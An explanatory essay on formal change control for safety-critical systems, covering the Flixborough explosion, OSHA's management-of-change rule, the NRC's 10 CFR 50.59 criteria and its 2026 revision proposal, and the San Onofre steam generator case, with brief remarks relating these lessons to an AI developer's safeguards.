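# Formal change control for safety-critical systems, and its use for AI safeguards

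## What change control is and why it exists

Change control is the practice of describing a proposed change to a system, assessing it in writing, having someone other than its proposer review it, and approving it before it takes effect. Chemical plants, nuclear power stations, aircraft manufacturers and software companies all use some form of it. Chemical engineers call it management of change.

Change control is needed because a safety analysis covers only the plant that engineers analysed, with its particular vessels, pressures and operating procedures. The recorded description of that plant, together with the analysis showing it safe, is the baseline. If someone swaps a part or alters a procedure, the old analysis may no longer hold. Often nothing looks wrong, and the plant may run well for weeks while its operators rely on a safety margin that no longer exists. The same is true of an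 AI developer's safeguards, the measures that limit harm from an AI system, such as misuse classifiers and access limits. Test results from before a safeguard changed may not apply to the system afterwards.

### The Flixborough explosion

The standard example is the explosion on 1 June 1974 that destroyed the Nypro works, a plant at Flixborough, Lincolnshire, that made a raw material for nylon. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged about 1,800 houses. A Court of Inquiry traced it to a length of temporary pipe (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975).

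The plant passed hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through six reactors in a row, each 14 inches lower than the one before. The working pressure was 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is about 1 bar), and safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm². On 27 March 1974 staff found the fifth reactor leaking, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack in it about six feet long. Staff at a meeting that day decided to remove the reactor, bridge the gap with a pipe and restart the plant.

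The openings on either side were 28 inches wide, and the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so the workshop had to weld three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg, with a flexible bellows at each end. Nypro's staff calculated that the pipe would carry the flow, but when they checked that it would withstand the working pressure, they treated it as a straight pipe.

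That shape created a force nobody had considered. The pressure produced a thrust of about 38 tonnes at each end of the assembly, and because the two thrusts were out of line, they created a turning moment on the pipe. This moment is PA × 2e, where P is the pressure, A is the cross-sectional area of the bellows, and 2e is the distance between the lines of the two thrusts. Each bellows has to resist it with a sideways force F = PAe/L, where 2L is the distance between the centres of the bellows. At Flixborough, F was about 2.8 tonnes, whereas bellows in normal service should carry no sideways force.

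The manufacturer's guide warned against this arrangement unless the pipe had proper support, but nobody at Nypro consulted it. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff tested the finished assembly with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm², but only for leaks. The relevant British Standard called for a strength test above the safety-valve pressure, and the court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly. The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April.

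The plant ran with the bypass for two months. During start-up, at least one control-room technician routinely let the pressure climb to about 9.2 kg/cm² before venting it. According to the Department of Employment report, this was not dangerous on the original plant, because the safety valves would open at 11 kg/cm² whatever the technician did. With the bypass in place, part of the plant could fail before the valves opened. Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* gives the likely failure pressure as 10.3 to 10.4 bar. The valves still worked and the technicians' practice had not changed, but because of the bypass the valves no longer made that practice safe, and no one knew.

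The immediate cause of the pipe's failure is less certain. The court blamed pressure and temperature somewhat higher than the bypass had previously been exposed to. Later experiments, which Turney describes, showed that water mixing with hot cyclohexane could have caused a sudden pressure rise of almost 4 bar. The British safety regulator's own summary, HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, still includes the possibility that a fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe came first, a theory the court examined at length and rejected. The dispute matters little here because, on any of these accounts, Nypro had put the bypass into service without a full assessment.

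Other changes besides the bypass also escaped review. The reactor had cracked because staff had sprayed it with cooling water to dilute a small leak, and the water contained nitrates, which attack steel under stress. In late 1973 Nypro had switched off the reactors' stirrers to save power and, seeing no loss of efficiency, left them off; on the water theory, this may have contributed to the explosion. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in 1974, and Nypro had not replaced him. An engineer at the National Coal Board, a part-owner of the company, was available to give advice, but nobody had asked him. He told the court that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors before any restart.

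A review might not have caught all of this. In *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, Mundy (2024) doubts that a review would have caught the problem with the cooling water unless it had brought together a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes.

### The duty in US law

The court recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that an officially recognised person inspect hazardous pressure systems after any significant modification, before the systems went back into use. US chemical plants have had a legal duty to manage change since 1992, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*. The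 rule is now in the Code of Federal Regulations as 29 CFR 1910.119.

Paragraph (l) of the current text, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, obliges employers to have written procedures for managing changes. Before any change goes ahead, those procedures must address:

- the technical basis for the change;
- its impact on safety and health;
- the modifications it requires to operating procedures;
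- the time period the change needs;
- the authorisation it requires.

The employer must also train the affected workers before start-up and update the plant's written safety information, which is the baseline in the sense used above. It includes the safe upper and lower limits for pressure and temperature, the consequences of going outside them, and the design basis of the relief valves. If a change is large enough to alter this information, another review before start-up must confirm that the equipment matches its design specification.

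If asked for the technical basis of the bypass, Nypro's managers could have offered a flow calculation and a pressure check on a straight pipe. The question about operating procedures might have led someone to examine the start-up practice.

The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the design specification. Every other change is covered. Fitting a new bellows of the original type would be exempt, but replacing a reactor with a 20-inch dog-leg would not. OSHA's guidance on the standard also mentions revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms. It warns especially about temporary changes, which have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets a time limit and monitors it. OSHA's later *MOC System Design* also treats as changes longer intervals between inspections, running a process while a safety system is out of service,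 and cutting the number of operators on a shift. On that view, Nypro should have reviewed the works engineer's departure as a change.

Paragraph (l) lists what an employer has to address but sets no standard for an acceptable answer. It does not require a reviewer independent of the proposer. The employer decides who authorises which changes, and certifies at least every three years that it has checked its own compliance.

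### Steps and roles

Other industries fill these gaps in their own ways, but the sequence of steps is much the same everywhere.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The organisation keeps a current description of the system and of the analysis showing it safe | The system's owner |
| Proposal | Someone sets out the change, its purpose and its technical basis | The proposer, usually also the change's advocate |
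| Screening | A first check decides whether the change needs a full written evaluation | Staff who know the baseline |
| Evaluation | A written assessment measures the change against fixed criteria | Specialists, often from the proposer's team |
| Independent review | A second party looks for errors and omissions | A reviewer who did not prepare the change and does not answer to its advocate |
| Approval | Someone with the authority to refuse accepts or rejects the change | A manager, a regulator or a colleague |
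| Verification | Someone checks that the change as installed matches the change as approved, and that it works | An inspector or tester |
| Record | The organisation files the case and updates the baseline | The system's owner |

An advocate, in this scheme, is a person or AI system inside the organisation who argues for a change.

Screening matters more than its place in the table suggests. Most changes are small, and staff would soon work around the process if every change were evaluated in full. OSHA accepts a checklist reviewed by one authorised person where the effect is minor and well understood, and suggests a hazard evaluation with sign-off from operations, maintenance and safety departments for a significant design change. However, a change wrongly screened as minor skips every later check. Those at the Flixborough meeting took the bypass for a "routine plumbing job", so nobody began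 the study that would have shown otherwise.

Verification catches a different failure, in which someone identifies a needed measure but nobody carries it out. One engineer at Nypro sketched a proper support for the pipe, fixed to the base of the missing reactor, but he did not insist on it and nobody built it. The pipe went into service resting on scaffold poles meant to hold it during assembly. Mundy argues that a working process would have recorded the missing support as an action and tracked it until someone closed it.

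In the better systems he describes, a database blocks a change from moving to its next stage until someone competent to approve it has signed, and the seniority of the approver rises with the risk that remains. Managers track how many temporary changes are overdue. Plants that run through nights and weekends also need an emergency route, with a shortened review first and a fuller one as soon as possible. He concedes that rigour and speed conflict, since a slow process delays safety improvements too.

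### Who gives approval

Industries differ more over who may approve a change than over the steps before approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner of a US nuclear plant can approve changes up to a set point, called the approval threshold, but needs the regulator's consent beyond it. Paragraph (l) of the chemical rule has no such threshold, so the employer can approve even the largest change itself.

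In aviation, the regulator approves changes to a certified design either directly or through delegation, where it authorises a company's own staff to make findings on the regulator's behalf. Software companies mostly rely on colleagues. Another engineer reads the change, or a committee called a change advisory board reviews it before release.

Each arrangement has a weakness that follows from its design. An owner that screens its own changes also decides which of them the regulator will see. A regulator is outside the company but gets most of its information from it. A delegate is paid by the firm whose work he or she judges. Colleagues understand the system well and can answer within hours, but they usually share the proposer's deadline and often the same manager.

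### Why an advocate has an advantage

In all three arrangements, someone inside the organisation wants the change, and that person has an advantage over the reviewer even if they are honest. The advocate usually knows the proposal best, and also writes the case and so chooses which calculations the reviewer reads. Nypro's staff correctly found that the bypass pipe was wide enough and that, as a straight pipe, it was strong enough. A reviewer who saw only those two results would have found no error in them. The problem was a calculation that nobody had done, and a missing calculation is much harder to spot on paper than a wrong one.

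The advocate of a change also loses something definite and soon if it is refused, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain, may come much later and may fall on other people. Flixborough had no identifiable advocate, because the court could not establish who had first suggested the bypass, but nearly everyone at the meeting wanted the plant running again. In the Department of Employment report, the court clears them all of knowingly taking a risk with safety, but has "no doubt" that the wish to resume production led them to overlook the danger of restarting without inspecting the other reactors. It largely blames the same wish for their failure to see that the bypass was an engineering problem at all.

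The inquiry produced a second example. An expert witness who believed that the 8-inch pipe had burst first wanted to show that gas escaping from the split in it would have shot upwards. His first model, a small pipe with a machined cut, threw its flame mostly sideways. He then closed off part of the cut with a hose clip, got an upward jet, and reported that this version reproduced the real tear. After three questions from the court, he agreed that the real split had a flap which the clip did not imitate, and that with such a flap the gas would have gone even further sideways. The court accepted that he had believed his report, but thought that enthusiasm for the theory had led its supporters, all highly qualified, to miss defects they would otherwise have seen. The court had its own technical advisers and could question the witness in person at a public hearing, whereas the reviewer of an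 ordinary plant modification may have little more than the advocate's paperwork.

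## Deciding which nuclear plant changes need the regulator's approval

Owners of US nuclear plants make many changes each year without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses them. They can do this under 10 CFR 50.59, whose current text is in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*. The rule lists eight ways a change could undermine the analysis on which the NRC licensed the plant. The owner must get a licence amendment before making a change that meets any of these criteria, but can usually approve other changes alone and report them later.

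The owner's engineers should settle whether a change is safe during ordinary design work, before they use the criteria to decide whether the NRC needs to review it. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (NEI 96-07, 2000) describes the rule as a threshold for regulatory review and not a final determination of safety. Most plants use this manual. The Institute, which is the industry's trade association, sent the NRC a final draft in February 2000, and the NRC endorsed the version that followed in November.

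### Which changes the rule covers

The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses how it would behave in a set of assumed accidents. Under 50.59, the report includes the equipment, its required performance, and the methods of evaluation used to show that it will work. It also includes operating procedures, including how quickly the analysis assumes an operator will respond.

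The owner periodically sends the NRC updates to this report. The baseline includes the latest update and every change the owner has made since. Otherwise, two changes made in the same year could each rely on the same spare margin.

The owner first checks whether another rule governs the change. Emergency plans and quality assurance programmes, for example, have their own change rules. If the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating requirements written into the licence, the owner needs a licence amendment and can skip the eight criteria.

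Maintenance also falls outside 50.59, because owners assess its risks under a separate rule. The NRC's guidance for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), gives one test for whether work counts as maintenance, which is whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards. Temporary alterations that support maintenance are also exempt, unless the owner expects them to stay in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power. Other temporary changes get the same review as permanent ones. The bypass at Flixborough failed after about two months, which is less than the 90-day limit. An owner who was able to class such a pipe as support for a repair could have kept it out of 50.59, though the maintenance assessment would still have applied.

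### Screening for adverse effects

During screening, the owner asks whether the change could adversely affect a design function. A design function is, roughly, anything the safety analysis relies on a piece of equipment to do, including how fast and under what conditions. The term also covers what ordinary equipment does, if its failure could start an accident. Replacing an automatic action with a manual one counts as a change even if nobody touches the hardware, because it alters how the plant performs the function.

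An effect is adverse if it makes equipment less capable or less reliable, or takes it outside the range that the existing analysis covers. An owner who cannot rule out an adverse effect must carry out the full evaluation.

The NRC warns its inspectors about two shortcuts. One is to search the safety analysis report for the component's name and stop if nothing comes up. This can miss indirect effects, such as a new machine heating the room that holds another system's electronics. The other is to dismiss equipment because it is not formally classed as safety-related. The owner has to evaluate any change that adversely affects the function of equipment described in the report.

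The rule also requires the least record-keeping and reporting at the screening stage. Nothing in 50.59 specifically requires an owner to document a decision to screen a change out, although the NRC expects records under the plant's quality assurance programme. The owner does not have to report such changes either. If staff wrongly treat a change as routine, as they did at Flixborough, an inspector will find the mistake only by going through the plant's own files.

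### The eight criteria

A change that is not screened out gets a written evaluation against the criteria. The table states these criteria in plain words, with the dividing lines from the Institute's February 2000 draft and the NRC's guidance.

| | The owner needs an amendment if the change would: | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | make an accident already analysed more than minimally more frequent | An increase above 10%, unless the frequency stays below one in a million a year |
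| 2 | make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | More than double the likelihood, or any loss of redundancy or independence |
| 3 | more than minimally raise the radiation dose from an accident | More than a tenth of the remaining margin, or a dose above the NRC's guideline for that accident |
| 4 | more than minimally raise the dose from an equipment malfunction | The same as for accidents |
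| 5 | make a different type of accident possible | The new accident is about as likely as those already analysed |
| 6 | make possible a malfunction with a different result | The result is new, whatever the cause |
| 7 | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Any amount |
| 8 | depart from the method of evaluation in the safety analysis report | The new result gives more margin, or the NRC has not approved the new method for that use |

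Criterion 5 excludes accidents that would require several independent failures at once. The Institute's example of an accident that a change could bring under the criterion is several steam generator tubes bursting together. Steam generators are heat exchangers whose thin tubes separate reactor water from the steam that drives the turbine. A plant's original analysis may have treated this accident as too unlikely to consider, but if a change made it credible, the owner would need an amendment.

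Criterion 6 concerns the result of a failure. A new pump may fail to run for a reason that could not have stopped the old one, but the criterion is not met if the safety analysis already covers a pump that does not run. An open vent line on the discharge side of an emergency cooling pump might meet the criterion, because it could let voids form in the system and stop it working properly. The owner still has to consider new causes of failure under criterion 2, since they may make a malfunction more likely.

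The barriers in criterion 7 are the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system and the containment building. The criterion makes no allowance for minimal effects. A change may use up margin below the design limit, but it may not take the plant past the limit, and the owner may not move the limit. The evaluation must also cover indirect effects. For example, reducing the flow of a backup pump that feeds the steam generators could leave more heat in the reactor coolant, which would raise its pressure. The owner would have to compare that pressure with the limit even though the change did not alter the coolant system itself.

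### How much is "minimal"

Most judgements about frequency and likelihood are qualitative. An engineer considers whether the change has a discernible effect that can be attributed to it, and treats an effect too small to separate from the uncertainty as negligible. The numerical thresholds apply when the owner has done a calculation.

The factor of two for malfunctions is less generous than it looks, because it applies to components. Doubling the failure rate of a whole emergency power system would probably make a complete loss of power more than 10% more frequent, which would meet criterion 1. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft also requires approval for any change that reduces redundancy or takes stresses above the design code, whatever the calculated likelihood.

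For dose, the allowance depends on how much room is left:

allowance = 10% × (regulatory limit − current calculated dose)

The draft gives dose limits of 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid for a member of the public near the plant, and 5 rem to the whole body for control-room operators. For some of the more likely accidents, the NRC's Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff use to assess licence applications, has lower guideline doses, and the new dose must not exceed those either.

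The draft's worked examples show how the two conditions interact. In one, a change would raise the thyroid dose in a fuel-handling accident from 50 rem to 70. The increase of 20 rem is within the allowance of 25, and the new dose is below the guideline of 75, so the owner may make the change without approval. In another, the dose would rise from 25 rem to 65. The increase of 40 rem exceeds the allowance of 27.5, so the change needs approval even though the final dose is lower than in the first example.

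### What ten small changes can do

Suppose a hypothetical plant has a calculated dose of 10 rem for some accident, a limit of 25 rem and no lower guideline. The margin is 15 rem, so a change may add at most a tenth of that, 1.5 rem, without the NRC's approval. A change that added 2 rem would need an amendment, even though the resulting 12 rem would still be less than half the limit.

Suppose the owner uses the full allowance, and the dose rises to 11.5 rem. The next calculation starts from 11.5 rem, because the draft defines the current dose as the one in the most up-to-date analysis of record. The margin is now 13.5 rem, and the new allowance is 1.35 rem. Each change that uses the full allowance leaves 90% of the previous margin, so after n such changes the dose is 25 − 15 × 0.9ⁿ rem.

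| Changes made | Dose (rem) | Margin left (rem) | Next allowance (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 11.50 | 13.50 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 12.85 | 12.15 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 16.14 | 8.86 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 19.77 | 5.23 | 0.52 |

After ten changes, the dose has nearly doubled and about 65% of the margin is gone, all without a license amendment. If the owner had proposed the whole 9.77 rem increase at once, it would have been six and a half times the allowance for one change.

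The allowance shrinks as the margin does, so changes made without approval can never raise the dose to 25 rem. A guideline from the Standard Review Plan would limit these increases sooner. If this accident had a guideline of 15 rem, a fourth full-sized change would raise the dose to 15.16 rem, so the owner would have to make that change smaller. Above the guideline, the allowance falls to about 0.1 rem for each change. In one of the draft's examples, a dose already over its guideline rises from 77 to 77.1 rem without approval.

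However, the formula does not include a running total of past increases. Neither does the test for accident frequency, where the 10% applies to the frequency before each change, so the steps get larger. Ten successive increases of 10% would make an accident about 2.6 times as frequent. The main check on this growth is qualitative. The industry sorts accidents into broad classes by expected frequency, and a change that moves an accident into a more frequent class needs approval.

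It would be unusual for a plant to have ten full-sized increases in the dose from one accident. But all ten evaluations could be correct, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have no reason to object.

### Arguments the rule does not accept

The rule and the NRC's guidance close off several arguments that an advocate might naturally make.

Each criterion in 50.59 applies separately, so a gain on one cannot offset a loss on another. If a modification would make an accident slightly more likely but much less harmful, its advocate may be right that the overall risk would fall, but has to make that argument to the NRC in an amendment request. This delays some worthwhile changes, but it means the owner's own reviewers never have to weigh a probability against a dose using figures the advocate supplied.

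The NRC requires owners to review unconnected changes separately, so that a change that adds margin cannot hide one that the NRC would want to see. Owners may review together changes that depend on each other, such as a larger pump and the extra cooling water it needs.

The scope of that exception has been disputed. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) records that, when the NRC revised the rule, some commenters wanted to evaluate together any changes planned as parts of a single project to improve performance or safety. The NRC's 2001 guidance is stricter and allows this only for changes that are inseparable for functional reasons. The Institute's draft is looser, since it also allows owners to combine changes made together "to address a design or operational issue". A broad reading of that phrase could cover most of a large project, such as the replacement of the steam generators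 at San Onofre in California.

The owner must also explain its reasoning in writing and list the documents it consulted and the assumptions and judgements it made. The NRC does not accept a completed checklist as an evaluation. A minor change may need only a brief account, but a reviewer must be able to follow it to its conclusion without consulting the person who prepared it, because nobody else could check an explanation given only in conversation.

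A self-contained document can still leave something out. The NRC's guidance partly addresses this by listing what each evaluation should consider, including whether the preparer has identified all the relevant accidents and what would happen if the affected system failed. At Flixborough, nobody calculated the sideways force on the bellows. The second question would at least have given someone a reason to do so.

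The requirement for an independent reviewer comes mostly from the technical specifications, not the rule itself. At most plants, the specifications require an on-site group to review modifications that affect safety, though the group's members work for the owner.

### Changing the calculation instead of the plant

An engineer can also increase a plant's margin on paper by changing the calculation method, without changing the plant itself. Criterion 8 exists for this reason. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of a containment building with a design limit of 50 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), for which the existing method predicts a peak of 45 psig in an accident. If a revised method predicts 40 psig, the calculated margin doubles even though the building is no stronger, and the owner could use the extra margin to justify later changes. The revision therefore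 needs the NRC's approval. If the revised method predicts 48 psig, the owner may adopt it without approval, because it reduces the margin.

In this context, the NRC calls the move from 45 to 48 "conservative". For physical changes, by contrast, a conservative change takes the plant further from its limit.

Owners may accept a slightly more favourable result without the NRC's approval if it is "essentially the same" as the old one, meaning within the analysis's margin of error, and they do not rely on the difference to show that the plant meets a requirement. They may also switch to a different method that the NRC has already approved for the same purpose. They must then use all of it and observe its conditions, so they cannot pick out only the parts that help them.

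It can be hard to tell a method from its inputs. Flow rates and temperatures are normally inputs, and a change to one of them is a change to the plant, which the owner judges by the other seven criteria. In a harder case described in the draft, a utility had calculated the energy released by a broken pipe with the reactor at 105% of its nominal power. The NRC noticed that some of the other assumptions were too favourable, but accepted the analysis because the high power figure made up for them. Later the utility dropped its plan to raise the plant's power and wanted to redo the calculation at 100% and use the margin elsewhere. The draft treats the 105% figure as part of the method because the NRC's approval had depended on it, so the change does not screen out, even though 100% seems a more accurate input.

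Owners also have to assess a new calculation method separately from any physical change, so an advocate can't justify a modification by pairing it with a more favorable calculation and citing the combined result.

### Amendments, records and reports

When a change meets any criterion, the owner applies for a licence amendment and may not put the equipment into use until the NRC approves it. In the meantime, the owner may start installing the equipment at its own risk, as long as the installation and any testing do not need approval. The NRC accepted this arrangement in 1999 after owners pointed out that complex modifications can take months or years to install. As a result, the NRC may be judging a modification on which the owner has already spent a good deal of money.

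When a change meets no criterion, the owner keeps the written evaluation on file. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. At least once every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises its evaluation, so the NRC may first hear of a self-approved change up to two years after it took effect. The report does not include changes that the owner screened out.

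### Why the NRC dropped the "unreviewed safety question"

The rule dates from 1962. The NRC's predecessor revised the criteria in 1968, and they did not change again until the NRC overhauled them in 1999. Before the overhaul, an owner needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". Such a question existed if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", if a different type of accident or malfunction might become possible, or if the change reduced the margin of safety defined in the basis for a technical specification.

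Read literally, that wording covers any increase, however small. Owners and the NRC had interpreted it differently for years, and the disagreement became acute in 1996, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. The Institute complained that owners were preparing amendment requests for changes with little or no effect on the plant, and that some had withdrawn beneficial changes after learning they would need an amendment. If so, the low threshold was preventing some safety improvements.

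The NRC also concluded that the name encouraged people to confuse whether a change was safe with whether the agency needed to review it. The 1999 revision dropped the name, allowed minimal increases, defined the main words in the rule and split the old compound test into eight criteria. The limits on barriers and methods replaced the "margin of safety" test. A few commenters thought the revision unnecessary and wanted the NRC to endorse the industry's existing guidance instead.

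One advantage of the old wording is that, read strictly, it would have required NRC approval for each of the ten changes in the invented example, giving the NRC ten chances to notice the trend in the dose.

### The 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing the rule in two places. The proposal was part of a document of more than 550 pages, issued under Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which told the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the NRC announced the proposal on 1 July, published it on 16 July and took comments until 31 August.

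NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes one amendment that would give owners a numerical alternative to criteria 1 and 2. Owners could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often different combinations of failures would lead to serious harm. Its two main outputs are the frequencies of damage to the reactor core and of a large, early release of radioactive material. The NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application, and the model would have to fully cover the change. The owner would also have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that no single failure is disastrous. The route would be optional, and the other six criteria would still apply.

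The numerical limits appear in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter of 24 July from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's statutory panel of outside experts.

| | Largest increase from one change (per reactor-year) | Ceiling for the plant's total (per reactor-year) |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
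| Large early release | 5 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Unlike the dose formula, this scheme limits the total, though the limit is high. A hypothetical plant with a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 could make about 160 changes of the largest permitted size before reaching it.

A single total also weakens the rule against offsetting. If a change makes one accident more likely and another less likely, the two effects partly cancel in the core damage frequency, whereas the current criterion 1 applies to each accident separately. The NRC sees the combined picture as a strength because risk models give an integrated view of the plant and can reveal weaknesses that the traditional analysis misses. That is a fair point about the models, but using a single total means trusting the owner's model with a trade-off that currently goes to the regulator.

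The other amendment would let an owner change a method of evaluation without approval if the NRC had approved the owner's programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Broadly, such a programme tests whether the software solves its equations correctly and whether the results match reality, and estimates how large the errors may be. The NRC would judge the programme instead of each new model, although it would still have to approve a programme tailored to each method. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages owners from adopting more accurate tools because they need a licence amendment to use them. It also notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has already moved towards assessing the credibility of models in this way. In the containment example, the owner could adopt a new method that lowered the predicted pressure from 45 to 40 psig without separate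 review, provided the method passed the programme's tests.

The advisory committee supported the proposal "at a high level". Its main concern about 50.59 was that the draft guidance has detailed numbers for risk but says little about how an owner should decide whether safety margins and defence in depth remain adequate. The draft asks the owner to document and justify its conclusion, which takes considerable qualitative judgement. NRC staff currently check such judgements when they review risk-based amendment requests, but under the new route the owner would make them without that review. The committee advised the NRC to concentrate on these assessments in its early audits or inspections of self-approved changes, and to adjust the guidance if they proved weak.

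The NRC expects the amendment on methods to be particularly useful for advanced reactors, which will produce data as they operate. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the amendment might be difficult to use for those reactors because they have so little operating experience.

The committee's remedy depends on inspectors, but the NRC is cutting inspections. On 25 March 2026 it voted for a smaller programme. Together with savings from 2025 and further proposed cuts to security inspections, this reduces baseline inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the reduction by citing 25 years of safe operation and how few findings some inspections produce. Each site keeps its two resident inspectors, but the NRC will consolidate inspections in engineering and other areas at plants that perform well. Owners could not use the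 new route during those 25 years, so the safety record is weak evidence of how well they would judge their own margins under it. The NRC could still direct some of the remaining hours to the first self-approvals, as the committee suggested.

The NRC is also narrowing the committee's role. In November 2026 it announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

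The July proposal was not final by 22 October 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC completed a different rule that day, on the use of test data from government demonstration reactors, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations finalised under the executive order. The July proposal still appears not to have been final by early December, which leaves the eight criteria of 1999 in force.

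## What went wrong at San Onofre

Southern California Edison replaced the four steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant in 2010 and 2011. Its own staff decided that, apart from some changes to the technical specifications, the work did not need the NRC's approval. One of the new generators leaked after about 11 months, and neither reactor ran again. Whether Edison needed a licence amendment is a separate question from whether the design was sound, and much of the later argument came from treating an answer to one as an answer to the other.

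### The replacement and the leak

San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 each had two steam generators, which were wearing out. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014), Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2004 to build replacements, in a project expected to cost about $680 million. In June 2006, Edison told the NRC that it planned to replace the generators under 50.59.

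The new generators handled the same heat load as the old ones, but their design differed. Each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, with thinner walls and a different alloy. The tube supports also differed, including those at the bends at the top of the tubes. Edison's 2009 screening still described the change as "a replacement in-kind" in form, fit and function. St. Onge later sent the screening to the NRC in *Supplemental Document Submittal Regarding Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2013).

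On 31 January 2012, an alarm in Unit 3 showed that reactor water was leaking through a tube into the steam side. The leak was about 75 gallons a day, half the licence limit, but it was growing, so operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated that the release gave a member of the public less than a millionth of the annual dose limit. The damage to the tubes was more worrying, because more than 100 had worn against one another and eight of the 129 that Edison pressure-tested failed, which meant those eight might have burst in some accidents. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling. In June 2013 Edison announced that both units would close for good.

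### The error in the design

Steam and water flow past the outside of the tubes. Above a critical speed, the flow adds energy to a tube's vibration faster than damping removes it, and the tubes can swing far enough to hit each other. Engineers call this fluid-elastic instability. Southern California Edison's *cal response letter* attributed the wear to high steam speeds, a high void fraction (the share of the mixture's volume that is steam) and too little contact force between the tubes and the bars meant to stop them vibrating.

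Mitsubishi had calculated the flow with a computer model called FIT-III. Vibration depends on the flow speed in the narrow gaps between tubes, which varies with how the tubes are arranged. Inspectors found that Mitsubishi had not properly adjusted the model's gap speeds for San Onofre's triangular tube pattern (NRC, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station*, 2013). The vibration analysis therefore showed much more margin than the real generators had.

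Both units had the same flow conditions, yet almost all the tube-to-tube wear was in Unit 3. A technical evaluation quoted in *San Onofre steam generators*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, attributes the difference to contact forces, which were twice as high in Unit 2. By this explanation the extra force protected Unit 2, but according to the post, the designers had considered it undesirable.

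The 2013 inspection found that during the design, Edison staff had questioned on "numerous occasions" FIT-III's results and whether it was the right model to use. The staff eventually accepted the design as Mitsubishi proposed it. Mitsubishi had also hired consultants with experience of large steam generators, but did not rigorously evaluate all the concerns they raised about the model.

### Why the evaluation could not reveal it

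A 50.59 review determines only whether a change needs approval, so Edison should already have confirmed that the design was sound. That check falls under a separate NRC quality rule, which requires someone other than the original designers to do it. The NRC found that Edison had violated this rule at both units. Edison's staff then based the 50.59 review on the vendor's results, and a reviewer could have used those figures to answer every question correctly without finding the error.

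The criterion on methods of evaluation might have brought FIT-III to the NRC's attention, but it covers only methods described in the final safety analysis report (FSAR). *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes (2014)*, a blog's collection of extracts from the Inspector General's report, quotes an NRC inspector who reviewed the case in 2012 as saying, "if the methodology is not in the FSAR, they didn't depart from it." He was apparently talking about the flow model. NRC staff also noticed that Edison had changed the old generators many times over 25 years without updating the report. An incomplete baseline can therefore make review easier to avoid, because a new design has less to depart from.

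Even so, Edison's screening had a visible gap. It lists the design functions of the tubes and their supports, starting with keeping flow-induced vibration to acceptable levels in normal operation. It then concludes that the new generators would not adversely affect three functions: containing reactor coolant, transferring heat, and removing heat after an accident. That conclusion leaves out vibration. The closest the screening comes to covering it is a general statement that the differences would not affect any design function, and the document does not mention FIT-III.

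Edison did not address vibration and found no adverse physical effect, so it marked seven of the eight criteria "N/A", including the one on whether equipment would be more likely to malfunction, and evaluated only some changes in calculation methods. If it had addressed vibration, it would probably have cited Mitsubishi's analysis and reached the same answer, but a reviewer could at least have questioned that analysis.

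### Faults in the paperwork

The best-known fault concerns a different calculation, for which Edison had switched from one stress-analysis program, ANSYS, to another, ABAQUS. Edison treated the switch as a change to part of an existing method, which is acceptable if the results are essentially the same, and reported that the two programs agreed within 1% on sample problems. The NRC decided that ABAQUS was a different method, so Edison should have shown that the agency had approved it for the intended application, and recorded a minor violation.

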